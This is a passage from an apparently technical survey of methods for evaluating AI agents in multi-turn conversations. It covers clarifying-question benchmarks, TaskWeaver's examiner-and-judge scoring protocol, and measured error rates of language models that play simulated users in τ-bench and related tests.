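| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |

An agent could probably have told the summaries from the full reports by length alone, but most still did badly. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question, while Llama nearly always asked one under the strong instructions, whichever report it had. The wording of the instructions changed some error rates by more than 60 points, so asking rates from benchmarks with different wording are not comparable. *LHAW* (2026), for instance, warns its agents that the task may be missing critical information and that an automatic grader will look for exact answers. People who use agents at work are unlikely to give that warning.

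*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the decision to ask without using an examiner. It has 1,020 ambiguous queries, each with a clarifying question and six different simulated replies, which makes 6,120 dialogues. After a precise reply or a refusal, the model should answer. After a vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong reply, it should normally ask again. An earlier benchmark, ClarQ-LLM, also covers clarification over several turns, but it has no such unhelpful users, according to the *ClarifyMT-Bench* paper. *ClarifyMT-Bench* is still a fixed test, because the dialogue up to each decision is already written, but scoring the decision to ask gives it a better target. Nobody answers the model's own question, though, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have reached a right answer.

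Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, but their results are more mixed when separated by kind of reply. Qwen-2.5-7B does answer too early. It decided correctly after 96.6% of precise replies but only 36.5% of vague ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ask too much. Claude decided correctly after 36.8% of precise replies and 94.8% of vague ones, and Gemini accepted a refusal only 14.5% of the time. The average over all six kinds of reply does not show this difference. By the benchmark's own labels, a model that always asked again would average about 67%, higher than OpenAI o3's 64.2% and not far below the best model's 77.1%.

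### What the agent asked, and how often

An agent may be right to ask and still ask about the wrong thing. If the tester keeps a list of the missing facts, a program or a judge can match each question against it. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of website building, calls the result a clarification hit rate. Trinh and colleagues use two figures. Recall is the share of the missing facts that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that were about a missing fact. They combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

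Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four out of five missing facts has a recall of 80%, but if it asks 50 questions to find them, its precision is only 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Precision and recall also show how agents fail. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex had a precision of 55.3% and a recall of 14.0%, so it asked reasonable questions but far too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher recall, 59.2%, but a lower precision, 35.6%.

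Chen and colleagues require only full recall for a pass. They argue that many tasks have several valid solutions, so an agent can reasonably ask something that is not on the tester's list, and a penalty for low precision would be unfair. That is a good objection, but their rule does not penalize the agent that asks 50 questions. A tester who can quantify the value of the user's time could instead subtract c for each question. If c is 0.05, 50 questions would subtract 2.5, more than the credit for finishing the task, while one reasonable question that is not on the list would subtract only 0.05.

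In most benchmarks, the list of missing facts comes from whoever removed them. In MT-InfoSeek, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, logic determines what is missing. The benchmark has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In one example, an animal can swim and may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to tell all four apart. An agent may need fewer facts, since gills alone identify the shark. The benchmark runs each problem with every possible answer, so an agent cannot do well by always guessing the most likely one.

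This makes it possible to score the questions separately from the answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues call an agent's information sufficient if it leaves only one possible answer, whether or not the agent then gives that answer. An agent can guess correctly without sufficient information, or have it and still be wrong because it reasons badly.

On the logic problems, models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time, but they misjudged how much was missing. With two facts missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it, and no model picked the right pair in more than 40% of cases. They also tended to stop asking too soon. A poor first question did little harm if the next was better. For 12 of 14 models, conversations with a poor first question and a good second one ended with sufficient information almost as often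 (within five points) as those with a good first question. Grading only the first question would therefore underrate some agents. In four of the five subjects, the agent picks its questions from a fixed list, so the results there don't measure how clearly it would phrase them, and no question is treated as more burdensome than another.

The number of questions an agent asks is informative only alongside what the agent learned. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.02 questions per bug and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.03. *Ambig-SWE* estimates how much each agent learned by comparing numerical representations of the text it had before and after the conversation, and the scores were almost equal (0.179 and 0.171). Claude Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked only about what it could not find. A user would probably prefer that, even though both agents ended up with much the same information.

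### What the agent did with the reply

Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 scored almost the same on this measure (0.136 and 0.135), but Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the bugs and Haiku 26.8%. Programming skill explains part of the gap. To test only how well models use replies, Huang, Zhang and colleagues took finished games of Twenty Questions, gave several models the same questions and answers, and had them name the object. Stronger models named it correctly more often.

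Chen and colleagues read through their agents' failures and describe five common ones:

- The agent does not notice that it needs to ask.
- It notices a problem but invents the missing information.
- It asks so vaguely that the user cannot help.
- It gets a useful reply, then forgets a requirement from the original request.
- It asks several questions at once and applies the replies to the wrong ones.

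The last two can happen only after someone replies, so a fixed test that stops at the question will never reveal them. Some of the benchmark's users also make mistakes. In one task, the user wants to return some recent purchases. When the agent asks which ones, the user says the last 32 orders, but the account doesn't have that many. The user meant four, and says so if the agent points out the problem.

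Agents can do worse when information comes in pieces, even if they don't need to ask for it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks and split each instruction into short statements. One problem begins with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later statements add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. They gave 15 models the original instruction, the statements as a single list, or at most one statement per turn.

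With the list, the models achieved 95.1% of their score with the original, so the rewording did little harm. With one statement at a time, their scores fell by 39% on average, even though they could attempt several answers and the conversation ended as soon as one was right. The models often made assumptions early, produced a full answer too soon and then stuck to it. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times and found that the gap between a model's good and bad runs (its 90th and 10th percentiles) also more than doubled.

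The simulated user in this experiment gives the next fact whether or not the model asks, so the experiment measures how models use information, not how they seek it. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and the size of the drop may be quite different for current models. The design still works for any model, because giving the same task both whole and in pieces separates the effect of the conversation from the difficulty of the task.

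In a further test on four kinds of task, Laban and colleagues added a last message that repeated everything the user had said. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it achieved with the original instruction. It now had all the facts in one message, but its earlier attempts were still in the conversation.

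## The examiner and judge protocol, step by step

The same agent may ask a question on one run and not on the next, and a live examiner can handle both cases. In one demonstration, TaskWeaver forecasts the price of QQQ, an American stock market fund, for the next seven days. Its developers warn that a repeat may go differently because the agent may ask which forecasting method to use.

Qiao and colleagues released the first version of the TaskWeaver paper in November 2023. The project published Li and Zhang's blog post on evaluation on 7 May 2024, and Qiao and colleagues describe the method and report results in the June 2024 version of the paper. Li and Zhang wanted a test that works more like a human, who can understand the context and meaning of an agent's output.

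### The steps

Each test case has a task description for the examiner and a ground truth for the judge. The test then runs as follows:

1. The examiner receives the task description.
2. The examiner opens the conversation by presenting the task to the agent.
3. The agent works on the task and replies with a question, a progress report or a solution.
4. If the reply is not a solution, the examiner answers any question from the task description and keeps the conversation on the task. It may not give hints or any part of a solution. The test returns to step 3.
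5. If the reply is a solution, the examiner stops the conversation and forwards the solution to the judge.
6. The judge compares the solution with the ground truth.

Steps 3 and 4 can repeat any number of times, so in practice a tester also needs to limit the number of turns, in case the agent never offers a solution.

The amount of detail in the opening message in step 2 can affect the score. TaskWeaver's developers note that more concrete requests usually lead the model to better plans and code. An examiner that includes the whole task description in its first message therefore sets an easier test than one that starts with a short request and waits for questions.

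In step 4, the examiner has to distinguish facts about the task from help with it. If the agent asks which column of a table contains the sales figures, the answer is a fact that a real user would know. Telling the agent to remove duplicate rows before adding up the figures is a hint, unless the task description includes that step. If the task description doesn't answer a question, the examiner can only reply that the user has no preference or does not know, because a made-up answer could lead the agent to a result that the ground truth doesn't allow.

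Step 5 gives the agent one attempt. The examiner should stop even if the solution looks wrong, because a reply such as "Are you sure?" would be a hint if it came only after wrong answers. But an agent may present half its solution and intend to continue. If the examiner mistakes that half for the complete solution, the agent loses the points for the rest.

### Scoring points

Qiao and colleagues use scoring points, which are separately judged requirements, each worth a set number of points. Let wᵢ be the number of points for requirement i, and let zᵢ be 1 if the judge finds that the agent met it and 0 if not. With n requirements, the normalised score is

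S = (w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The normalised score is the share of the available points that the agent earned, so it lies between 0 and 1. Averaging normalised scores gives a case worth six points the same weight as a case worth one.

An early prompt for the judge, *evaluator_prompt.yaml*, is available in a third party's copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code. The judge, which the prompt calls the evaluator, receives the agent's output and one statement and decides whether the two agree. It replies with a "reason" field, which explains the decision, followed by an "is_hit" field, which contains "yes" or "no". A program can read the "is_hit" field and add up the points. Because the reason comes first, the model has to write its explanation before it gives its verdict.

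This makes the judge's job fairly narrow. It only has to check whether "the detector flagged eleven readings" means the same thing as "There are 11 anomalies", which doesn't require the ability to find anomalies.

Much of the difficulty is in writing the statements. The judge's prompt doesn't describe the task, so each statement has to make sense without that context. For example, "The answer is 11" could seem to agree with an output that reports 11 rows and 3 anomalies, even if 11 was meant to be the number of anomalies. The prompt also gives no guidance on rounding. If the statement gives an average of 4.2 and the agent reports 4.23, the judge has to decide whether they agree, unless the statement includes an acceptable range.

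An answer that omits the fact being checked is harder to judge. Suppose the statement is that there are 11 anomalies, and the agent replies only that it has marked the anomalies on a chart. This reply neither confirms nor contradicts the statement. A judge that takes agreement to mean the absence of conflict would award the point, but one that looks for the number would not. The prompt allows only yes or no and does not specify which reading is right. Whoever writes the statement can avoid the ambiguity by wording it as "The agent reports that there are 11 anomalies".

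Statements that combine two requirements cause a similar problem. If an agent has to report both the number of anomalies and the date of the largest, a single statement covering both gives no credit for getting only one right. With two statements, the judge can assess each requirement separately, and the author can give more points to the more important one.

### A full run

Qiao and colleagues show a conversation in which a user asks TaskWeaver to detect anomalies, or unusual values, in a dataset. The agent asks which columns to use. The user names ts for the times and val for the values, and the agent reports 11 anomalies.

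The example below applies the protocol to this conversation. The agent's question, the column names and the 11 anomalies come from the paper. The task description, the examiner's other replies and the points are illustrative.

The examiner receives instructions to ask the agent for the anomalies in a series of measurements stored in a database. It should not name the columns in its opening message, but it should give their names, ts and val, if the agent asks. The examiner opens by asking the agent to find the anomalies in the database.

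The agent makes a plan and starts writing code. It can call TaskWeaver's plugins, which are ready-made pieces of code. One of them, sql_pull_data, takes a request in ordinary language and returns a table from a database. The agent uses it to load the measurements, then asks which columns contain the times and the values.

The examiner answers that the columns are ts and val. TaskWeaver has kept the table in memory, so the agent can continue without loading it again. It runs an anomaly detection algorithm and reports 11 anomalies. The examiner recognises this as a solution, ends the conversation and forwards it to the judge.

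If the agent had asked how many anomalies the user expected, the examiner would have had to decline, because that number is the answer. If it had asked which detection method to use, the examiner would have found nothing about this in the task description and left the choice to the agent.

That second reply could lead to unfair scoring later, because "anomaly" has no single definition. One method flags every value more than three standard deviations from the average, and another compares each value with its neighbours, so they may well find different numbers of anomalies in the same data. If the ground truth is 11 because the author used the first method, an agent that sensibly chose the second could lose points. The author can prevent this by naming the method in the task description or by accepting the result of any reasonable method.

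Suppose the case is scored on three requirements worth six points in total. The agent gets one point for taking the data from the database, two for asking which columns to use, and three for reporting 11 anomalies. The table shows how four runs would score if the judge had the information to assess all three requirements.

| What the agent does | Database (1) | Question (2) | Result (3) | Normalised score |
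|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the columns and reports 11 anomalies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Guesses the columns correctly and reports 11 anomalies | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Asks about the columns, then makes an error and reports 9 anomalies | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Loads the data, then stops with an error message | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

Whether the second agent should lose two points depends on how safe its guess was. With columns named ts and val, guessing is fairly safe. If the table also had a column named val_adjusted, asking would be wiser. A requirement to ask makes sense only if the author has decided that a competent agent could not find the answer by looking at the data.

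On the actual anomaly detection case, TaskWeaver with GPT-4 received 4 points and a normalised score of 0.67, so the maximum was again 6. With GPT-3.5 it received 0. GPT-4's score matches the second agent's in the illustration, but GPT-4 may have lost its two points for reasons other than failing to ask. If the 4 is an average over two runs, one run may have earned all 6 points and the other only 2.

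### Solution or chat history

According to the paper, the examiner forwards the solution to the judge. According to a summary of the project's documentation, the judge also receives the chat history. The early prompt is closer to the paper's account because it provides only the agent's output and a statement. In the earlier conversation notation, the paper's judge computes J(aₙ, y*), where aₙ is the agent's final message. A judge with the chat history computes J(H, y*), or at least judges the part of H that the examiner could see.

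The difference affects the first two runs in the table, whose final messages could both read "I found 11 anomalies in the val column." A judge that sees only this message can't tell which agent asked about the columns, so it has no good basis for awarding those two points. If it withholds them from both agents, each scores 0.67. A test with this kind of judge should therefore leave out requirements about the agent's conduct, or have a program check them against the transcript.

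An agent may also spread its solution over several messages. It might report the 11 anomalies, ask whether the user would like a chart, and finish with a message giving only the chart's location. The examiner should arguably have ended the conversation when the agent reported the number. If it continued and forwarded only the last message, the judge would not see the number. If the judge also received the chat history, it could find the number there.

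But a chat history can contain several answers. If the correct count is 11 anomalies and the agent reports 11 but then changes its answer to 12, a judge that looks for the correct answer anywhere in the conversation would wrongly award the points. The tester needs a rule for which answer counts, and the agent's last one is the natural choice. The judge also needs to check the examiner's messages. If the examiner revealed that there should be 11 anomalies and the agent repeated the number, the final message would be correct, and only the history would show that the agent was told the answer. The tester would have to instruct the judge not to count such a run.

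Even the chat history may not be enough to check the first requirement in the illustration, that the agent took the data from the database. Confirming this requires a record of the code the agent ran.

### The results from 2024

Qiao and colleagues ran the protocol at least twice on each of their own 23 test cases. They also adapted 816 data science problems from DS-1000 and used 258 data analysis questions from the InfiAgent-DABench benchmark. The agent in each comparison was TaskWeaver, using either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are of historical interest.

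| Test cases | Number | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues' own | 23 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Adapted from DS-1000 | 816 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| InfiAgent-DABench | 258 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

The paper in one place gives GPT-4's score on the 23 cases as 0.85, but the individual case scores average 0.87, a difference of about half a test case. The effect of strict matching was measured on DSEval, a benchmark that used its own comparison of executed code, so those results do not test the protocol.

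The gap of 0.45 on the 23 cases is too large to attribute to chance. Even if every case had been scored all or nothing and the two sets of scores were independent, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be only about 0.24. But TaskWeaver's developers also wrote these cases, so the 0.87 doesn't show how well it would have done on other people's tasks.

The DS-1000 results also show that a judge can be inflexible even when the examiner is live. Many of the low scores came from mismatched row labels and data types, which suggests that at least some verdicts depended on a strict comparison of the data.

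GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all three sets, as expected, but this is weak evidence for the protocol because DSEval's fixed rules put the two models in the same order. Testing whether the protocol gives better verdicts than keyword matching would require scoring the same runs both ways and having people settle the disagreements. Qiao and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

The anomaly detection run shows why the comparison would be useful. Once the examiner has answered the agent's question, searching for "11" in the final message would usually give the right verdict, so the model judge adds little on the most important requirement. The judge would matter much more on a task that ends in a written explanation. An average score for the whole protocol doesn't separate the examiner's contribution from the judge's.

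Qiao and colleagues also did not measure how often the judge agreed with human graders. A person could read all 92 conversations, which come from two runs of 23 cases with two models. Random mistakes by the judge are unlikely to explain the gap between the models. If the judge had reversed 5% of its verdicts at random, the scores of 0.42 and 0.87 would correspond to true scores of about 0.41 and 0.91, a slightly larger gap. A judge that favoured confident or well-written reports could distort the comparison more, because its mistakes would benefit one model more than the other.

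The paper doesn't measure how well the examiner followed its rules either. Someone could have read the 92 conversations, checked every examiner message against the task description, and counted the hints, invented facts, and late or early endings. These mistakes may also affect agents unequally, because each question an agent asks gives the examiner another chance to reveal too much. An agent that asks no questions can benefit only from what is in the opening message.

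## The examiner's rules, and how often simulated users break them

An examiner has to open the conversation, answer the agent's questions, keep to the task and stop at the right time. It can fail by volunteering or inventing facts, drifting from the task, or stopping too early or too late. The direct evidence on how often this happens comes from simulated users, mostly the simulated customers in τ-bench and its successors. These customers do the same four jobs but also have preferences and a personality to act out, so they have more rules to break.

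### How τ-bench works

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. The instruction for one customer, Mei Davis, gives her name and postcode, what she wants to return and exchange, and how she would choose between the two. It adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database, which in the shop tasks covers 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. It also has to follow a written policy. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to find out every item the customer wants to exchange before it acts.

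The customer normally ends the conversation by sending a stop marker. A program then computes the reward

r = d · t

where d is 1 if the final database is identical to the stored one, and t is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required string. Otherwise d and t are 0. An agent that processes Mei Davis's return correctly but mentions only one of the two amounts therefore scores 0. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can also pass while breaking the policy, for instance by making the return without asking her to confirm it.

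The reward also depends on the customer's behaviour. If the model playing Mei Davis insisted on the exchange, contrary to her preference, the database would end up in the wrong state, and the agent would fail for doing what it was asked.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extended the design by letting the customer act as well as talk. In the new telecom tasks, the customer's phone doesn't work properly. The model playing the customer has 30 tools for checking and changing the phone's settings, and the agent has separate tools for the customer's account. In one task, the phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can't touch the phone, so it has to guide the customer through both repairs. A program then checks whether the phone has service.

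In τ²-bench, the model playing the customer gets an instruction that lists what the customer knows and, where it matters, what the customer doesn't know. General rules forbid the model to make up anything else. It should wait for a question before giving a piece of information, and use a tool only when the agent asks. It can end the conversation with one of three markers, which mean that the goal is met, that the agent has transferred the customer to someone else, or that the instruction doesn't cover the situation.

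### How each job goes wrong

Simulated users can disclose information too early, even in their opening message. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, quote a simulated phone customer who opens with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent needs this information to find the account and is supposed to ask for it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that simulated users include more specific information in their messages than people do. Some also confuse the roles and introduce themselves as customer service agents. *ToolSandbox* (2024), an earlier benchmark of tool use, had the same problem and reports that the model playing the user followed its instructions better when they described the agent as another user.

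When an agent asks something unexpected, the simulated user may invent an answer. In an example from *ToolSandbox*, the user's only goal was to postpone a reminder to 5 p.m. the next day. When the agent asked about the reminder, the user made up its content. A simulated user may also report an action it didn't take. One of Jain and Sandhu's simulated customers wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. An agent that believes such a message may look for a different fault.

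A simulated user drifts when it asks for something other than what its instructions say. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) describes a user instructed to try Monday, then Tuesday, then Wednesday. After Monday failed, it skipped to Friday. If the ground truth is a Tuesday booking, an agent that books Friday as requested fails.

Stopping too early can cut off an agent that is about to succeed. In one τ²-bench conversation, the agent asked the customer to confirm a list of changes to an order. The customer confirmed and put the stop marker in the same message, so the agent never got to make the changes. In one version of Teja and colleagues' experiment, the user often stopped too late, booking a taxi and then asking for the other car models on its list. In a test like TaskWeaver's, an examiner that fails to stop may give the agent a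 second attempt or lead it to change a right answer.

### What the task description leaves open

Even an examiner that follows its rules perfectly has only a task description to work from, and an agent can reasonably ask about something the description doesn't settle. If the examiner invents an answer, the result may not match the ground truth, and if it declines to answer, the agent has to guess.

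Yao and colleagues met this problem with payment methods. If the instruction didn't say how a customer preferred to pay, the customer could answer differently each time, and the final database would vary. To fix this, they wrote an instruction, ran it with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the conversation, removed any ambiguity they found, and repeated. They ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked the tasks with low success rates. They later read 40 failed conversations with a GPT-4o agent and still traced 4 of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the instructions.

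Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) later found, in *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the customer had several payment cards and the instruction didn't say which to use, so an agent could match the ground truth only by luck. Testing the instructions with one agent reveals only the gaps that agent runs into, and a more thorough agent may ask questions that GPT-4 Turbo didn't ask.

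The third marker in τ²-bench lets the simulated user end the conversation when the instruction doesn't cover the situation. This doesn't help the agent, but it shows the tester which instructions need more detail.

*BIRD-INTERACT* (2025), a benchmark of database questions, lets the simulated user answer more questions by working out some answers from the stored correct query. The user can therefore see the solution and may reveal it. To check for this, the researchers wrote a separate test for simulated users, with 2,100 questions of three kinds. Some ask about ambiguities that the task's authors had noted, and the user should answer them. Others have answers that the user can infer from the correct query. The rest ask for the query itself, the structure of the database or step-by-step help, and the user should refuse. A tester could give any examiner a similar test before using it on agents.

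### Error rates from reading conversations

Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. An error counted as critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for a new set of banking tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the customer and various models as the agent. It reports only the number of conversations with critical errors.

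| Tasks | Conversations | Any user error | Critical user error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Shop | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |
| Banking | 194 | – | 2% |

Many of the errors did little harm. In 11 of the 20 shop errors and 19 of the 47 airline errors, the customer broke a rule about the form of the conversation, for example by sending a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Most critical errors in these tasks occurred because the customer left out a requirement or ended the conversation too early. In all eight telecom errors, the customer declared the transfer complete before the agent had made it.

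Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rates in telecom to the tools, which tie the customer's statements to the state of the phone. The difference between 40% and 16% is too large to be due to chance. But there were only six critical errors in the shop conversations and three in telecom, a difference that chance could easily explain. The telecom tasks also have simpler goals, which may be easier to follow with or without tools.

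The banking figure is 4 conversations out of 194, so the true rate is probably between 1% and 5%. The low rate could be due to the newer model that played the customer or to the more explicit instructions about what to do at important moments.

Some studies count errors per message, which makes errors look rarer than counting the conversations that contain one. Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 replies from AppWorld-UL's simulated user and judged 4 of them (1.3%) wrong. *COMPASS* (2025) reports failures to reveal information correctly in 4.0% of 198 replies from 45 conversations. At an average of 4.4 replies per conversation, about 16% of conversations would contain at least one failure if the failures were independent.

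Yano and colleagues compared three simulated users for their Japanese benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Sol classifying the errors. The best, GLM-5.2, made an error in 54–63% of conversations, depending on the agent, and a critical one in 18–24%. The worst, Qwen3-235B, made critical errors in 42–52%. These rates are much higher than those in the table but aren't directly comparable, because a model found the errors, unnatural Japanese counted as an error, and an error was critical if it affected the result in either direction.

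A second analysis suggests how much these errors lower the agent's score. GPT-5.6 Sol also classified failed runs by whether the agent, the user or the benchmark was at fault. With GLM-5.2 as both agent and user, it attributed the failure to the user in 43 of 834 runs, or 5%, although it had found critical user errors in 24% of conversations between the same two models. Both figures could be right, since a user's error can help the agent or occur in a run that would have failed anyway. A critical error rate of 24% therefore doesn't mean the agent's score is 24 points too low.

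Most of the failures caused by simulated users came from ending the conversation too early. The rules for ending it are in the general guidelines, which Yano and colleagues had translated into Japanese. When they put the guidelines back into English and told the simulated user to converse in Japanese, user-caused failures in the shop tasks fell from 125 to 57 across five agents. The customers' goals were the same in both versions, so an examiner's error rate can depend heavily on the language of its rules.

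### The same agent with seven simulated users

Jain and Sandhu measured how faithfully simulated users follow their instructions, separately from the agent's success. They ran an agent based on GPT-5.5 on 375 tasks from the airline, shop, telecom and banking sets, changing only the model that played the user. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote criteria based on the user's private instruction and the general rules, including the one against giving information before the agent asks for it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the conversations without being told which model had played the user.

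If conversation i has m criteria, let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the user met criterion j and 0 if not. The conversation's fidelity is

fᵢ = cᵢ₁ · cᵢ₂ · … · cᵢₘ

and the User Fidelity Score is the average of fᵢ over all conversations. A user that breaks one rule gets 0 for the whole conversation. With an average of 5.7 criteria per task, a user that met each one 95% of the time would score only about 0.75. The table gives averages over the four sets of tasks, and the cost covers only the simulated user.

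| Simulated user | Cost per conversation | Agent's reward | User fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.0063 | 0.720 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.0144 | 0.644 | 0.599 |
| Gemma 26B | $0.0147 | 0.720 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 31B | $0.0175 | 0.737 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | $0.0249 | 0.779 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.0558 | 0.796 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.1841 | 0.784 | 0.778 |

The agent's reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the customer. Each model played each customer only once, so a gap of up to about 0.06 between two models could be chance, but the 0.152 gap between the highest and lowest rewards is much larger.

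An agent can earn a high reward even when the simulated user breaks the rules. When Qwen3.6 35B simulated the user, the agent did almost as well as it did with Gemini 3.5 Flash, although Qwen broke at least one rule in nearly 40% of conversations. Simulated users broke a rule in 24.4% of all the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

Some user faults affect the agent's success rate much more than others. When the user deviated from its goal, which happened in 134 cases, the success rate was 51.5 points lower on average. Premature disclosure was the most common fault, with 480 cases, but the success rate was only 4.3 points lower, and in many of the comparisons it was higher. A tester who looks only at the success rate will therefore notice some of the goal deviation but hardly any of the premature disclosure.

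Premature disclosure did reduce the agent's work. In successful conversations, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user disclosed too much. If a test gives points for asking, as in the anomaly detection example, a competent agent could lose those points because the examiner had already answered. Disclosure also helps an agent that is bad at asking when the test scores only the result.

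Jain and Sandhu recommend choosing the cheapest simulated user that reaches the required fidelity. For a fidelity of 0.84, that would be Gemma 31B. Gemini 3.5 Flash's fidelity is 0.019 higher, but it costs 3.2 times as much. One run of all 375 tasks costs only about $7 with Gemma and $21 with Gemini. The difference matters more when a developer trains an agent in conversation. Jain and Sandhu estimate that 64,000 training conversations would cost about $1,100 with Gemma and $3,600 with Gemini.

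The fidelity scores also contain errors. In telecom, the tool records show whether users carried out the required actions on their phones. In 54 of 658 conversations, the user missed a required action, but in 23 of these the grader had passed the user on every criterion. The same model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, and manual author review covered ten tasks and 50 criteria or verdicts. Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent, so they could not show whether a bad simulated user harms some agents more than others.

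### How the agent affects the examiner

Teja and colleagues tested whether the wording of an assistant's replies affects how well a simulated user follows its instructions. They used Qwen3 235B as the user throughout and changed only that wording. They created 500 sets of instructions, each about 930 words long, which told the user to make several bookings in order and try alternatives when a booking failed. A script determined which attempts would succeed, and a run counted only if the user followed every step exactly.

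The simulated user completed 62.8% of the runs correctly when the assistant said only which task had succeeded or failed, and 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt. With the details repeated, the user didn't have to keep track of what it had already tried. An examiner will tend to be more reliable with an agent that habitually repeats details, and that agent may score higher as a result. Some of that advantage may be fair, since real customers also lose track, but it would probably be much smaller on a short task with a short description.

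### Remedies, and what they cost in realism

Yao and colleagues argue that real customers also make mistakes, and that agents should be able to handle them. This is a good defence of a simulated customer who approves a lamp without checking its features, but a weaker one of a customer who forgets her own preferences, because the ground truth still depends on those preferences. A tester who wants forgetful customers can write them into the instructions and adjust the ground truth to match.

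The simplest remedy is to control what the examiner knows and may say. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, uses the same opening message in every run and gives the simulated user a list of facts that it may disclose. Only the agent can end the conversation; otherwise, the test stops after ten more user messages. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), which tests whether agents can work out what a user likes, goes further. Its simulated user can't leak the preferences because it doesn't have them, and when an agent asks for more information, the user gives a reply written in advance. These restrictions make the user less realistic, because a real customer knows many things that aren't on a list and varies the wording of requests.

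Tools keep a simulated user from inventing some facts by giving it something to consult. They work well for a phone, whose settings a program can imitate, but they can't supply a preference, such as which colour of shirt the user likes. They also help only if the user calls them, and the customer who wrote about turning off airplane mode never called the tool to do it. Unlike many real callers, the τ²-bench customer reads the screen correctly and asks for one instruction at a time.

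Testers can also decide in advance how the user will react. In Shi and colleagues' banking tasks, one rule is that if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The model improvises the rest of the conversation. In *TurnFlow* (2026), a program makes all the user's decisions, and a language model only interprets the agent's messages and words the replies. Replacing that model changed the pass rates of four agents by at most four points on 100 scenarios. AppWorld-UL's scores also varied little depending on which model played the user (a standard deviation of 2.2 points). Both variations are smaller than Jain and Sandhu's, but the tasks are different, so tighter control may not fully explain the gap. A scripted user reacts only in ways that its author foresaw, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lack the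 varied expertise and imperfect language of real customers.

For long tasks, the simulated user can keep notes. Teja and colleagues had it record the current task, what it had tried, how each attempt turned out and what to do next. The notes raised the share of correct runs from 80.0% to 93.5%, averaged over five styles of assistant reply, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst styles from 30 points to about 5. When the notes left out whether the last attempt had succeeded, users kept ordering taxis and only 35.0% of runs were correct, compared with 72.6% for the same assistant without notes. With a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, even the full notes reduced the share from 25.2% to 16.8%.

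Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, are more sceptical of notes that a model rewrites freely. Their simulated user keeps its goals in a stack, a list in which it deals with the top item first, and changes the list only through fixed operations such as adding or removing an item. They compared this with other methods on shop tasks, with six models playing the user, and scored behaviour out of 100. Averaged over the six models, the user with the stack scored 84.0, compared with 68.7 for one that checked each message before sending it, 67.3 for a plain simulated user and 66.1 for one that tracked its goals in free text. The free-text method came from *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) and differs from Teja and colleagues' notes, so the two results don't contradict each other. Qwen3-235B was both the agent and the judge in the *ARGUS* comparison,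 so the exact scores deserve some caution.

If errors still get through, a checker can void the run. Lee, Chay and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Query Execution*, did this for a benchmark of questions about hospital records. One model checked each of the user's messages before the agent saw it. After the conversation, another model reviewed the whole exchange, and if the user had broken a rule, the test started again with an explanation of the mistake. The commonest reasons for a rerun were:

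- The user left out a condition (41.8%).
- The user ended the conversation too early (19.5%).
- The user did something the instruction didn't mention (15.6%).
- The user broke a rule of style, for instance by revealing all its goals at once (15.4%).

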